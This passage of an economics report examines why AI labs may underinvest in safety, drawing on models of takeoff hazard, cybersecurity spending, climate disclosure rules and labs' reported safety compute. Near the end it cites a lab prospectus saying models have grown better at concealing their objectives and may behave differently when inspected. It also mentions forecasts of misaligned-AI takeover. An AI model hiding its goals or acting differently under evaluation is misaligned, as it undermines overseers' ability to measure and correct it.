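where G is the growth rate of total computing power, A is all the hazard still to come, q is the growth rate of service quality, and r is the discount rate on customers' services. The discount rate is the only term that favours doing safety research later, because it makes later losses to customers count for less.

Gan uses a discount rate of 3 percent a year. At that rate, the safety ratio should fall by at least 10 percent a month whenever the lab is free to adjust both shares. At 15 percent a year, it should still fall by at least 9 percent a month under the same formula. The discount rate would have to reach 100 percent a year to cancel the growth in computing power. When the danger and the technology change this quickly, ordinary differences between companies' discount rates hardly affect the timing.

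Delaying safety research could be better because stronger models might make it more productive, and knowledge gained from early models might not apply to later ones. Gan tests both possibilities in a paper on risk ceilings by asking when a lab should pause capability research for a year and put the computing power into safety.

If early safety knowledge doesn't fade and safety research doesn't become more productive during the takeoff, the lab should pause at the very start, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing at the start is still best even if research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff. If half of the early knowledge fades but productivity stays the same, the best time to pause is about two months in, though the gain from waiting is negligible. If both happen, the best time is after about nine months, and the chance of catastrophe falls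 to 27 percent instead of 30.

Pausing very late can do harm because the lab is already running a dangerous model by then, and little hazard is left for new knowledge to prevent. In Gan's scenario, a pause after about month 16 raises the total risk if the lab keeps safety research at its usual share.

### How much rests on judgement

The percentages in Gan's papers are calculated from a scenario and are not measurements of risk. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The example also includes a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if outside assessors cap each company's risk. Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start would have the same effect and uses this to infer the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured.

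Gan also cites lower forecasts. One group of forecasters puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5 to 10 percent. The relative benefit of early safety research does not depend on the starting risk. It cuts the total hazard over the takeoff by about half whether that risk is 75 percent or 25 percent, and it would cut a 5 percent risk to 2.6 percent.

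The productivity of safety research matters much more. If that productivity were a quarter of what Gan assumes and the underlying dangers stayed the same, the chance of catastrophe at full speed would be 98 percent. Raising the safety share to about 15 percent throughout would lower that chance only to 97 percent.

Gan's result also describes what a regulator should want, which may differ from what a lab would choose. A lab that followed the schedule would have less to sell at the start, when customers and investors are choosing which company to back, and the losses it prevented would have fallen mostly on other people. Policies that wait for capability thresholds tend to delay safety spending, so they suit this scenario poorly unless the thresholds are low or the lab prepares well in advance.

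### Profits that depend on survival

A company earns nothing after a catastrophe that destroys it, so the expectation of one makes later profits worth less. In Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab multiplies its future payoff by the chance that no catastrophe has happened, as well as discounting it for time. If the hazard is constant, a payoff in t years has the weight

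e^(−rt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−(r + λ)t)

with λ now measured per year. The hazard therefore works exactly like an addition to the discount rate. Suppose a lab discounts at 15 percent and believes that the hazard is 1 percent a month. It should treat profits that depend on its survival as if the discount rate were about 30 percent a year. A profit of $100 million in five years is then worth $27 million today instead of $50 million.

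The effect is far stronger in the takeoff scenario. With a 75 percent chance of catastrophe within 18 months, a lab should cut the value of any later profit by three quarters. Discounting at 15 percent a year would cut it by only about a fifth over the same period. The risk is like adding roughly 150 percent a year to the discount rate. A lab that believed this would have little financial reason to invest in anything that pays off after the takeoff, including safeguards against ordinary lawsuits.

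Safeguards against the catastrophe itself are different, because they lower the hazard λ and so make every later profit more valuable. A lab that expects a steady profit of π a year is worth about π/(r + λ). If yearly profit is $10 billion and r is 0.15, cutting λ from 0.12 to 0.11 would add about $1.4 billion to the lab's value.

The financial incentive to reduce the hazard slightly is weaker for a lab that considers disaster likely than for a more hopeful one. If the hazard were only 2 percent a year to begin with, cutting it by the same one percentage point would add $3.7 billion, because the lab could expect many more years of profit.

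The incentive to buy safety disappears if a lab believes it cannot change the hazard, for example because a rival would cause the catastrophe anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends heavily on developers' choices and rejects the view that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. On Amodei's view, a high hazard is a reason to spend more on safeguards, whereas an executive who thinks the odds are fixed would see it only as a reason to take profits sooner.

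## What does cybersecurity show about underinvestment?

Most companies already pay for protection against hackers. As with AI safety, they spend the money before any harm occurs, and outsiders such as customers bear part of the damage. But break-ins are common, so researchers can measure their cost and how companies respond.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

The standard model of how much to spend on security comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company has some information to protect, such as a customer list. If it spends nothing extra, an attack succeeds with probability v. Spending z dollars lowers that probability to S(z, v), and each dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company chooses z to maximize

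[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

where L is what a successful attack would cost the company, multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The first term is the expected loss that the spending avoids. The company should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss.

Suppose an attack is certain, a break-in would cost the company $10 million, and the chance of a break-in is

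S = 0.5 / (0.00001z + 1)

If the company spends nothing, the chance of a break-in is 50 percent and the expected loss is $5 million. The first $100,000 cuts the chance to 25 percent, and the next $100,000 cuts it to 17 percent. The company does best by spending about $607,000, or 12 percent of the $5 million expected loss, which leaves a 7 percent chance of a break-in. Halving that chance would cost another $707,000 and reduce the expected loss by only $354,000.

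Gordon and Loeb studied two families of functions that relate security spending to the probability of a breach. They found that the optimal amount to spend on security never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 percent, of the expected loss. For functions like the one in the example, the limit is 25 percent.

They also found that a company should sometimes spend nothing on its most vulnerable information, because protecting it costs too much. If AI-assisted hacking made each security dollar less effective, the company in the example should at first spend more to compensate, up to a total of $1.25 million. But once a dollar achieved less than a fiftieth of what it does now, the company should spend nothing.

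### Exceptions to the 37 percent rule

The rule assumes that the first dollar of spending helps and each further dollar helps less. Suppose a defence does nothing until the company has spent $4 million, and then stops the attack completely. The company should buy it to avoid an expected loss of $5 million, even though it costs 80 percent of that loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that their result depended on ruling out defences like this.

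Later work found more exceptions, which Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues (2021) review in *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*. Kjell Hausken showed in 2006 that the best level of spending can exceed 37 percent when the first dollars reduce risk only slightly and later dollars reduce it more. In 2012 Yuliy Baryshnikov showed that the rule holds when each extra dollar removes no larger a share of the remaining risk than the one before, a property called log-convexity.

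Attackers also respond to what they find. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) models an attacker who, like the company, weighs costs and gains, and finds that the company may do best to spend as much on defense as the entire potential loss.

Many AI safeguards are of little use when only partly in place. A lab may learn very little from half of a safety test, and a filter that blocks only some routes to a dangerous answer may not slow down a determined user. The 37 percent rule is therefore a poor guide to a lab's safety budget, although it still makes sense to compare the cost of each further step with the loss it prevents.

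### When outsiders bear most of the loss

Suppose the break-in in the example would also cost customers and other outsiders $30 million, bringing the total harm to $40 million. The company would still do best for itself by spending $607,000, but the best amount for the company and outsiders combined is about $1.31 million. The extra $707,000 would prevent $1.41 million of expected harm, most of it to outsiders. Although the total harm is four times the company's own loss, the best amount to spend only slightly more than doubles, because each additional dollar prevents less harm.

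Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended their model in 2015 to include harm to outsiders. The 37 percent limit then applies to everyone's expected loss, so it can exceed the company's entire expected loss. This happens once the external harm is at least 172 percent of the private loss, because the total is then at least 2.72 times the private loss, and 37 percent of 2.72 is about 1. In the example, the external harm is 300 percent of the private loss, so the upper limit is about $7.4 million. The best amount to spend, counting everyone's losses, is less than a fifth of that.

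Gordon, Loeb and colleagues also interviewed executives who make security decisions. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015) reports that these executives gave little, if any, thought to harm outside their companies. Their companies spent between 3 and 12 percent of their information technology budgets on security. In *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), the White House's Council of Economic Advisers warned that companies may rationally spend less than society would want because some of the harm falls on others.

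### Adding a discount rate

The original model covers a single period, so discounting plays no part in it. Krutilla and colleagues instead treat security as a stock of software, equipment and training that protects a company for years while gradually wearing out. For the breach function in the example, the best value of that stock is

K = (√(α × E / (r + δ)) − 1) / α

where E is the expected yearly loss without protection, r is the discount rate, δ is the share of the stock that wears out each year, and α measures how much protection a dollar buys (0.00001 in the example). The table assumes that the company faces the same attack every year and that 30 percent of its security wears out annually.

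| Discount rate | Best stock of security, counting only the company's loss | Counting everyone's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | $1.05m | $2.19m |
| 15% | $0.95m | $2.01m |
| 25% | $0.85m | $1.81m |

A company that discounts at 25 percent and ignores outsiders' losses would hold $0.85 million of security. If the right discount rate for society is 8 percent, the best amount is $2.19 million. Lowering the company's rate to 8 percent would close about 14 percent of that gap. Making the company pay for everyone's losses would close about 71 percent, even if it still discounted at 25 percent.

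Discounting matters little here because security starts working immediately and wears out within a few years, so most of the harm it prevents would happen soon. Discounting would matter more for a long-lasting safeguard against a harm ten years away. The split also assumes that outsiders bear three quarters of the loss.

*Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the model over several periods and shows that the prospect of a new technology can reduce how much a company should spend today, because current defences may soon be obsolete.

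### What a breach costs the company

Most breaches cost companies little relative to their revenue. Sasha Romanosky, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, analysed a private database of 12,000 cyber incidents compiled for the insurance industry. The typical incident cost about $200,000, roughly as much as a typical company's yearly security budget, according to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016). Most incidents cost less than 0.4 percent of annual revenue, whereas companies may lose about 5 percent to fraud, according to an estimate Romanosky cites.

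Romanosky suggested that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". The security expert Bruce Schneier, discussing the same results in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016), argues that companies often do better financially by underspending on security and paying for the breaches. The two views are compatible, because the right amount for shareholders can be too little for customers. Romanosky counted companies' costs, such as investigations, notices to customers and lawsuits, but not the time and money that customers lost.

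A few incidents also cost far more than is typical. The Cyentia Institute's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* examined 103 extreme incidents with a median loss of $47 million. In 22 of them, which cost $8 billion in total, attackers used known flaws that the victims could have patched. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research group, similarly finds that many incidents still begin with weak passwords, phishing emails or unpatched software.

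A large company has thousands of flaws to patch and learns which one mattered only after an attack. The low cost of fixing that one flaw therefore doesn't prove that these companies spent too little. To show that they did, researchers would need to compare the cost of patching all the similar flaws with the losses that patching them would have prevented.

### How investors react

Share prices may capture costs that a company's accounts miss, such as the loss of customers. In *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021) studied attacks in which hackers stole personal information from American companies between 2005 and 2017. When the hackers took financial information such as card numbers, the company's shares fell by about 1.1 percent over three days relative to the market. That is $110 million for a company worth $10 billion.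 After other attacks the fall was close to zero, though the three-day difference between the two groups could be due to chance.

Shareholders lost far more than the attacks directly cost. Companies lost $104 billion of market value in 75 attacks, and the direct costs researchers could find came to only about 1 percent of that. But the researchers had selected attacks after which the share price fell, so ordinary market fluctuations inflate the total. They also had cost figures for only 21 of the attacks, and in those, direct costs were about 7 percent of the fall in value.

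Even so, a company that counts only direct costs may spend less on security than its own interests justify. In the $10 million example, a company that overlooked lost customers and estimated its loss at $1 million would spend about $124,000 instead of $607,000. That mistake would hurt its shareholders even if no outsiders were harmed.

Other studies cast doubt on the size of these losses. Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore (2026), in *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?*, review research in which shares fell by as much as 18 percent in the year after an attack, barely moved, or rose. Gordon and colleagues found that major breaches often reduced earnings in the same year but usually had no significant long-term effect on the share price.

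Investors may also demand higher returns from companies vulnerable to hackers. *Cybersecurity Risk* (Florackis, Louca and colleagues, 2023) compared the risk disclosures of companies that hackers had attacked with those of other companies, and used the differences to score every listed American company. Shares in the most exposed companies returned up to 8.3 percent a year more than others, but did badly in periods of high cyber risk. If the extra return is compensation for that risk, better security could lower a company's cost of capital. Security spending, like insurance, would also warrant a lower discount rate than the company's other projects.

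The 8.3 percent figure is doubtful because it exceeds the 5-point premium assumed earlier for the whole stock market. Exposed companies are often in information technology, so part of the return may reflect the success of that industry.

### Waiting for a breach

In 2003 Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued that companies can have good reason to put off some security spending until a breach shows they need it. Their argument applies the general case for waiting under uncertainty, so a jump in spending after a breach does not prove that the company had been careless.

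Gordon and colleagues later examined major breaches at the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, the security company RSA and the bank JPMorgan Chase. After such breaches, companies immediately and significantly increased their security spending. Target, for example, lost the personal data of 70 million customers in 2013 and spent $100 million upgrading its systems, according to figures Kamiya and colleagues collected. These four companies were chosen because of their breaches, so we can't infer from them what typical companies do. But a survey by Gordon's team also found that companies with a recent major breach devoted a different share of their technology budgets to security.

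Boards also monitor risk more closely after a cyberattack. Kamiya and colleagues compared companies that had lost financial information in an attack with similar companies that had not been attacked. After an attack, the likelihood that a board explicitly monitored risk across the whole business rose by 19 percentage points more than in the comparison group. In their model, a fully informed company with enough money would not change its policies after an attack, because it would already have allowed for the risk. The change suggests that boards had underestimated the danger, though it could also be an effort to reassure investors.

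Mutallimov and colleagues followed spending at a larger group of companies. They matched the victims of 338 attacks on listed American companies between 2014 and 2025 with companies of similar size and profitability in the same industries. Two quarters after an attack became public, the victims' selling and administrative costs were about 7 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and their stock of buildings and equipment was about 4 percent higher.

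Security upgrades probably explain only part of these increases. Company accounts don't list security separately, and administrative costs include lawyers and public relations. The study's estimates imply $35 million of extra administrative spending in one quarter for a company that normally spends $500 million, far more than Romanosky's estimate of the total cost of a typical breach.

The response also depended on the type of attack. After data breaches, companies borrowed and invested more while their operating income held up. After ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's systems and demand payment, earnings fell and investment did not rise in the same way. Companies may spend more after data breaches because customers and regulators demand it, but the study does not test this.

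Waiting to learn from a breach is a much better strategy for companies that expect breaches to be frequent and affordable. According to a Cyentia analysis reported by Claims Journal (2020), each of the 250 largest American companies had roughly a 50 percent chance of a breach in a given year, while a small or mid-sized company had about a 2 percent chance. At those rates, a large company would wait two years on average for its first breach, and a smaller one 50 years. A breach that late might teach the smaller company little about the systems it uses now.

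### Where the comparison with AI fails

Some AI harms resemble data breaches. Chatbots give customers wrong answers, agents delete files and models leak private information. The company can often afford the cost. A lab can count such incidents, estimate how much a safeguard reduces them and spend more if they become common.

AI catastrophes leave no such record, and the Gordon–Loeb model excludes catastrophic losses anyway. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company cares only about its average loss, which they note is unrealistic when a loss is immense. A company that fears ruin may want to spend more than the model's optimum, but the judgment-proof problem may lead it to spend less.

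Gordon and colleagues found that chief finance and security officers struggle to estimate the cost of future breaches, even though they have years of incidents to draw on. A lab without such data has to guess, and its budget depends heavily on that guess. In the $10 million example, the best amount to spend is $607,000 if an unprotected company has a 50 percent chance of a break-in, $124,000 if the chance is 5 percent, and nothing if it is 0.5 percent.

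Insurers have also learned to price ordinary breaches, and they collect over $14 billion a year in cyber insurance premiums, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. That market still covers only a small part of the damage. American insurance claims came to about $3 billion in 2023, while White House economists estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the United States $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. FDD attributes the limited coverage partly to the risk that a single attack could hit many insured companies at once. A failure in a widely used AI model would create the same problem, and insurers would have even less evidence for setting prices.

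## Does disclosing long-run risk change what companies spend?

The worst damage from climate change, like much of the harm that AI labs warn of, is years away and will fall mostly on people outside the companies that cause it. Governments have tried to make companies act sooner by requiring them to publish their emissions and the climate risks they face. Economists have measured how companies responded, which gives some evidence of how AI companies might respond to similar rules.

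### Carney's argument about horizons

In September 2015 Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, told insurers that the worst climate damage would come too late to influence the people who could prevent it. Central bankers look two to three years ahead when they set interest rates and about ten when they assess financial stability. Credit ratings typically cover three to five years. Carney (2015), in *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon*, concluded that by the time climate change threatened financial stability, it might be too late to act.

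Discounting gives a harm less weight the further away it is, but a company with a fixed planning horizon ignores any harm beyond it. Suppose a lab would have to pay for the whole of a harm that is four years away. At an 8 percent discount rate, the $100 million safeguard from the earlier examples is worth $147 million, so the lab should buy it. A lab that plans only three years ahead would give the safeguard no value, and lowering the discount rate would not change that.

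Carney also explained how distant damage could cost companies money much earlier. Storms and floods already destroy property, and victims may sue polluters, though perhaps decades later. Third, new policies or technologies could suddenly make a company's assets less valuable, which Carney called transition risk. Keeping global warming below 2 degrees would mean burning only a fifth to a third of the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas. Investors who expected governments to enforce that limit would pay less for an oil company's shares today.

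To react this way, investors need to know which companies are exposed. Nearly 400 disclosure schemes already existed, but their requirements varied widely. Carney proposed a common standard. He also suggested that governments add guidance on future carbon prices and that companies test how they would fare in extreme scenarios.

### What the climate standards ask for

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that Carney chaired, set up the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). The TCFD published 11 voluntary recommendations in 2017 on governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets, according to *Understanding climate-related disclosures of UK financial institutions*.

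One recommendation is scenario analysis, in which a company describes how its strategy would hold up in several possible futures, including one where warming stays at or below 2 degrees. An oil producer might work out its profits if governments taxed carbon at $30 a tonne, and again at $150. The company doesn't have to say how likely each future is, so it can do the analysis even when nobody knows the odds. But it still needs probabilities to use the results in a net-present-value calculation.

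The successor standard, IFRS S2, came out in June 2023 and requires more disclosure. Companies must report emissions from their own operations (Scope 1), the energy they buy (Scope 2), and their suppliers and customers (Scope 3). They must also define "long term", explain how that definition relates to their planning horizons, and state how much capital they are putting towards climate risks and opportunities. The standard binds companies only where a government adopts it. Brazil made disclosures based on it mandatory for listed companies in January 2026, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Chart on Global Climate Disclosure Regimes March 2026* (2026).

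Companies reporting under IFRS S2 must also disclose whether they use an internal carbon price, which is an amount they charge their own projects for each tonne emitted, and how high it is. A price of $50 a tonne adds $5 million a year to the projected cost of a factory that would emit 100,000 tonnes a year, and managers see that higher cost when deciding whether to build it. The charge applies in the year of the emissions, though the climate damage may come decades later, so a high hurdle rate no longer discounts the damage to almost nothing.

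Whoever sets the carbon price still has to choose a discount rate. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $120 with a 2.5 percent discount rate and $340 with a 1.5 percent rate. IFRS S2 leaves the price to the company, which may choose a low one or none at all.

### What happened when companies had to disclose

Since October 2013, British companies listed on major stock exchanges have had to state their Scope 1 and 2 emissions in their annual reports. The law doesn't require them to emit less. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU between 2009 and 2018. It used emissions figures that independent verifiers had checked for the EU's carbon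 market. After the law took effect, the British companies' direct emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to the others.

The fall is surprisingly large given how little the law revealed. Anyone could already look up each factory's emissions in a public register, and more than two thirds of the British companies were already taking part in a voluntary reporting scheme. The law mainly made companies add up the figures and print the total where investors would see it. But the effect seems to have been temporary. The gap between British and other companies opened at once, lasted about two years and then closed.

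Downar and colleagues found no significant rise in capital spending or production costs. That is not surprising, since the cuts were small for companies of this size. The median British company in the sample emitted about 47,000 tonnes a year from the sites studied. Even at €100 a tonne, an 8 percent cut would cost less than €400,000 a year, compared with median sales of about $19 billion.

*Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) studied the same law and found that companies cut emissions by about 16 percent through costly changes to their operations. The paper's figures include emissions from purchased energy and come from voluntary reports and outside estimates. The 8 percent result uses better data, but it covers only direct emissions at European sites.

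Large industrial plants in the United States began measuring their emissions for the EPA in 2010, but the agency did not publish the figures until January 2012. This delay makes it possible to separate the effect of measuring emissions from the effect of publishing them. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) compared these plants with Canadian ones, some of which had been disclosing emissions since 2004. After publication, the American plants' emissions fell by 7.9 percent relative to the Canadian plants'. There was no significant change while the plants were only measuring and reporting privately, although Tomar had to estimate their emissions before 2010.

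Publication also seems to have increased spending. The American plants' owners raised capital spending by 2.5 percent of their assets relative to Canadian companies, though the increase later faded. Company accounts do not show how much of this money went on reducing emissions, but the plants emitted less while producing roughly the same amount.

### Why publication worked

In an earlier version of their paper, Jouvenot and Krueger found that large investors reduced their holdings in high-emission British companies relative to low-emission ones, and that bad press about high emitters increased. When companies first published their emissions, share prices fell for those that emitted more than their industry peers and rose for cleaner companies.

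Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public in the United States. Plant managers seem instead to have compared themselves with their rivals. Differences in emissions within industries shrank by 20 to 31 percent, and plants that looked dirtier than their peers made larger cuts afterwards. Some managers may have found savings this way, since companies sometimes overlook energy improvements that would pay for themselves.

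The cuts were also larger where a state's senators favoured action on climate change, which suggests that companies feared new laws. This is close to Carney's transition risk. A company that cares nothing about climate damage in 2060 may still want to avoid a carbon tax in three years. Disclosure can therefore influence a company that discounts the future heavily, because it adds a near-term cost.

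### Moving emissions out of sight

Britain's carbon disclosure law does not cover suppliers' emissions, and some companies seem to have shifted emissions to their suppliers. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* (Deng, Hung and Wang, 2024) compared 321 British companies with 522 companies elsewhere in Europe. The British companies' reported emissions fell, but their suppliers' emissions rose by 4.3 percent, leaving the total almost unchanged.

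Supplier emissions are hard to measure, and most of these figures are a data company's estimates. Jouvenot and Krueger, with a smaller sample, found no increase in supplier emissions. But Deng and colleagues also checked the direct emissions of listed suppliers, for which the data are more reliable. Those emissions rose at foreign suppliers and fell at British ones, which had to disclose their own emissions. At least part of the improvement in Britain therefore probably came from moving pollution abroad.

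### Disclosure that commits a company to nothing

Voluntary disclosure leaves companies even more room to choose what they reveal. In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler et al. (2022) used the language model ClimateBERT to analyse the reports of companies that publicly supported the TCFD. They concluded that this support was "mostly cheap talk" and that the companies chose to report mainly information of little financial importance. Publishing a target is riskier for a company than describing the committee that oversees climate risk, because outsiders can check whether the company meets the target.

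*How Cheap Talk in Climate Disclosures Relates to Climate Initiatives* (Leippold, Bingler and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study of 14,584 annual reports, found less cheap talk where investors engaged with companies directly through climate initiatives. Voluntary reporting frameworks did not solve the problem. Both studies analyse what companies wrote, and a company that writes vaguely may still invest. But the studies help explain why the strongest results come from laws that required specific numbers.

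### The climate rules in late 2026

Governments have since weakened several of these rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024, suspended it a month later because of lawsuits, and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. The rule has never taken effect. In September 2025 the EPA proposed ending most of the reporting programme that Tomar studied. Early in 2026 the EU narrowed its main sustainability reporting law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in yearly revenue.

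California has gone further than the federal government. Its law SB 253 requires emissions reports from companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in yearly revenue, as the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program notes. The first reports on Scope 1 and 2 emissions were due in August 2026, and Scope 3 reports are due from 2027. A companion law, SB 261, requires reports on the financial risks of climate change, but a federal appeals court blocked it in November 2025, weeks before the first reports were due.

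These reversals may also weaken the rules that remain. Carney said disclosure would make markets adjust earlier only if companies and investors found governments' climate policies credible. A company has less reason to prepare for a carbon limit that it expects the next government to repeal.

### What AI developers must publish

AI disclosure laws mainly require companies to describe how they manage risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

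| Rule | What the public sees | What goes to the regulator | Must companies publish what they spend on the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS S2 (climate) | Emissions, scenario analysis, any internal carbon price | Nothing separate | Yes, as capital put towards climate risks and opportunities |
| SB 53 | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | No |
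| RAISE Act | A safety framework and a report on each new model | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | No |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed | The full framework and model reports, and serious incidents | No |

The EU code comes closest to covering spending. Managers at companies that sign its safety chapter must make sure the teams responsible for risk have enough people, money and computing power. But the companies don't have to publish the amounts, so outsiders cannot compare their safety budgets.

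SB 53 covers catastrophic risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A developer must explain how it assesses and addresses these risks, but it need not estimate their probability in numbers or say when the harm might happen.

Tomar's results suggest that reports that only a regulator sees, such as the full model reports under the EU code and the summaries of internal risks under SB 53, may achieve little by themselves. But private reports could matter more if the regulator can act on them. The EPA collected emissions figures mainly to inform possible later rules, whereas the European Commission can demand changes to a risky AI model.

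The penalties also differ. The fine for violating SB 53 is at most $1 million, which Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in about 15 minutes. Under the AI Act, fines for general-purpose models can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

### How publication could change a lab's decision

A lab that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm would refuse the $100 million safeguard. But if the lab must publish which safeguards it uses, and customers who see that this one is missing would cut its profit by $120 million within a year, it should buy the safeguard however distant the harm is. Even discounted for a full year at 15 percent, the lost profit is worth $104 million today, which is more than the safeguard's price.

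For disclosure to change safety spending through customer pressure, customers must be able to compare labs and care about the difference. Many may not care about safeguards that protect only strangers, just as most people buy steel without asking about the mill's emissions.

Labs may also move risks to where the rules cover them less well, as British companies apparently did with emissions. If a lab has to publish safety tests when it releases a model, it could keep its most dangerous models for internal use, where they can still write code and carry out research. SB 53 covers internal use, but only through summaries sent to the regulator, so customers and rival labs could not use them to compare labs.

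### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic's prospectus illustrates that a company can describe its risks at length without quantifying them for investors. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business. Nolan quotes its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", along with passages about autonomous models that cause harm at scale and misaligned models that undermine the company's own safety research. None of the quoted warnings includes a probability, a date or a cost.

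American securities rules require companies to describe the risks that matter to investors, but not to estimate how likely those risks are. Companies also have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, because shareholders who later lose money will find it harder to argue that the company hid the risk. A long list of warnings is therefore weak evidence of how seriously a company takes any one of them. Mowshowitz, however, complains that this filing plays the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating AI alignment mostly as a routine problem.

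The warning is still unusual, and it could alarm customers and politicians as well as investors. But it does not help a shareholder judge how much Anthropic should spend on safety, because the same words would fit a 1 percent chance of losing the company or a 1 in 10,000 chance. For a trillion-dollar company, the first is an expected loss of $10 billion and the second is $100 million, so the first would justify a hundred times as much spending.

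Scenario analysis could make such warnings more useful without requiring a lab to invent a probability. The lab could estimate how much money it would lose if thieves copied its best model, or if a government banned the model for a year after an accident, and say which safeguards would reduce the loss. Investors could then apply their own probabilities and ask why the lab had refused a measure that looked worth its price.

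### AI risk has no tonne

Emissions are unusually easy to compare. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount wherever it is emitted, and a company can calculate most of its emissions from its fuel bills. Downar and colleagues point out that many other social and environmental goals lack an agreed measure, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has improved and almost impossible for outsiders to verify any improvement.

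Even measuring emissions in tonnes requires choosing a time period. Companies convert other gases into their carbon dioxide equivalent, and a tonne of methane counts as about 80 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years but only about 30 over a century. Regulators chose one period for everyone to use. The figure is imperfect, but it lets investors compare a cement maker's emissions with an airline's.

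AI developers have no such common measure. A catastrophe would appear in incident counts only after it had happened. Test results arrive earlier, but labs use different tests, and a score does not translate into expected deaths or dollars. Measurement may even become harder as models improve, because a model, unlike a furnace, may behave differently when it is being inspected. According to Nolan, Anthropic says in its prospectus that its models have become better at concealing their objectives or behaviour, and warns that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

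Until there is a better measure, disclosure rules may have to track the resources labs put into safety. Laws already define which developers they cover by computing power, and a lab could report how much of its computing power goes to safety work, how many staff do that work, and how long it tests each model before release. Outsiders could check some of these figures against the lab's records of chip use. There is a precedent in IFRS S2, which requires companies to disclose the capital they devote to climate risk.

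A lab could still report high spending and gain little protection. In Gan's model of an AI takeoff, extra computing power for safety research brings sharply diminishing returns. A lab could also raise its reported spending by relabelling ordinary reliability work as safety work. And it could drop safeguards that use little computing power, such as delaying a release, without changing the reported figure.

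Comparing themselves with rivals might lead companies to spend less as well as more. Among American factories, such comparisons mostly pushed the dirtier plants to catch up, at a time when their owners feared new laws. A lab that learns it spends twice as much on safety as its competitors may decide it can cut back, unless customers or regulators reward it for spending more. A required minimum would limit such cuts in a way that publishing the figures alone would not.

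## How much do AI labs spend on safety?

Two frontier labs published figures on their safety work in 2026. Anthropic estimated what share of its research computing power goes to safety, and OpenAI estimated what percentage its new monitoring adds to the cost of the work it covers. Neither figure is a safety budget in dollars, though Anthropic's total spending on computing gives a rough idea of what its share is worth.

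### Anthropic's 6 percent

The 6 percent cited at the start appears in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, 2026. A few days earlier, Dario Amodei called on the leading labs to slow down together. Any such agreement would need figures that outsiders could check. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that computing power is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

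Between July 13 and July 20, safety research took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. Safety took about 12 percent of the computing power for the part of that research that AI systems did themselves, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The 12 percent figure may become the more informative one, because Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

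Anthropic describes these shares as conservative. They exclude work that makes models both safer and more capable, and they exclude the filters that screen users' requests and the model's answers, which run on separate computing power. A single week is also a small sample. A large training run that week would lower the safety share even if the safety teams did as much work as usual.

To turn the share into dollars, we can start with Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a summary page from a research group that tracks the industry. It puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at close to $40 billion a year, based on the third quarter of 2026. Gan reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of its computing spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. If research took exactly 73 percent, and an hour of computing cost the same for every purpose, safety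 research would take 4.4 percent of the total, or about $1.75 billion a year. That would pay for the $100 million safeguard about once every three weeks. If Anthropic used all its computing power for research, the figure would be at most $2.4 billion.

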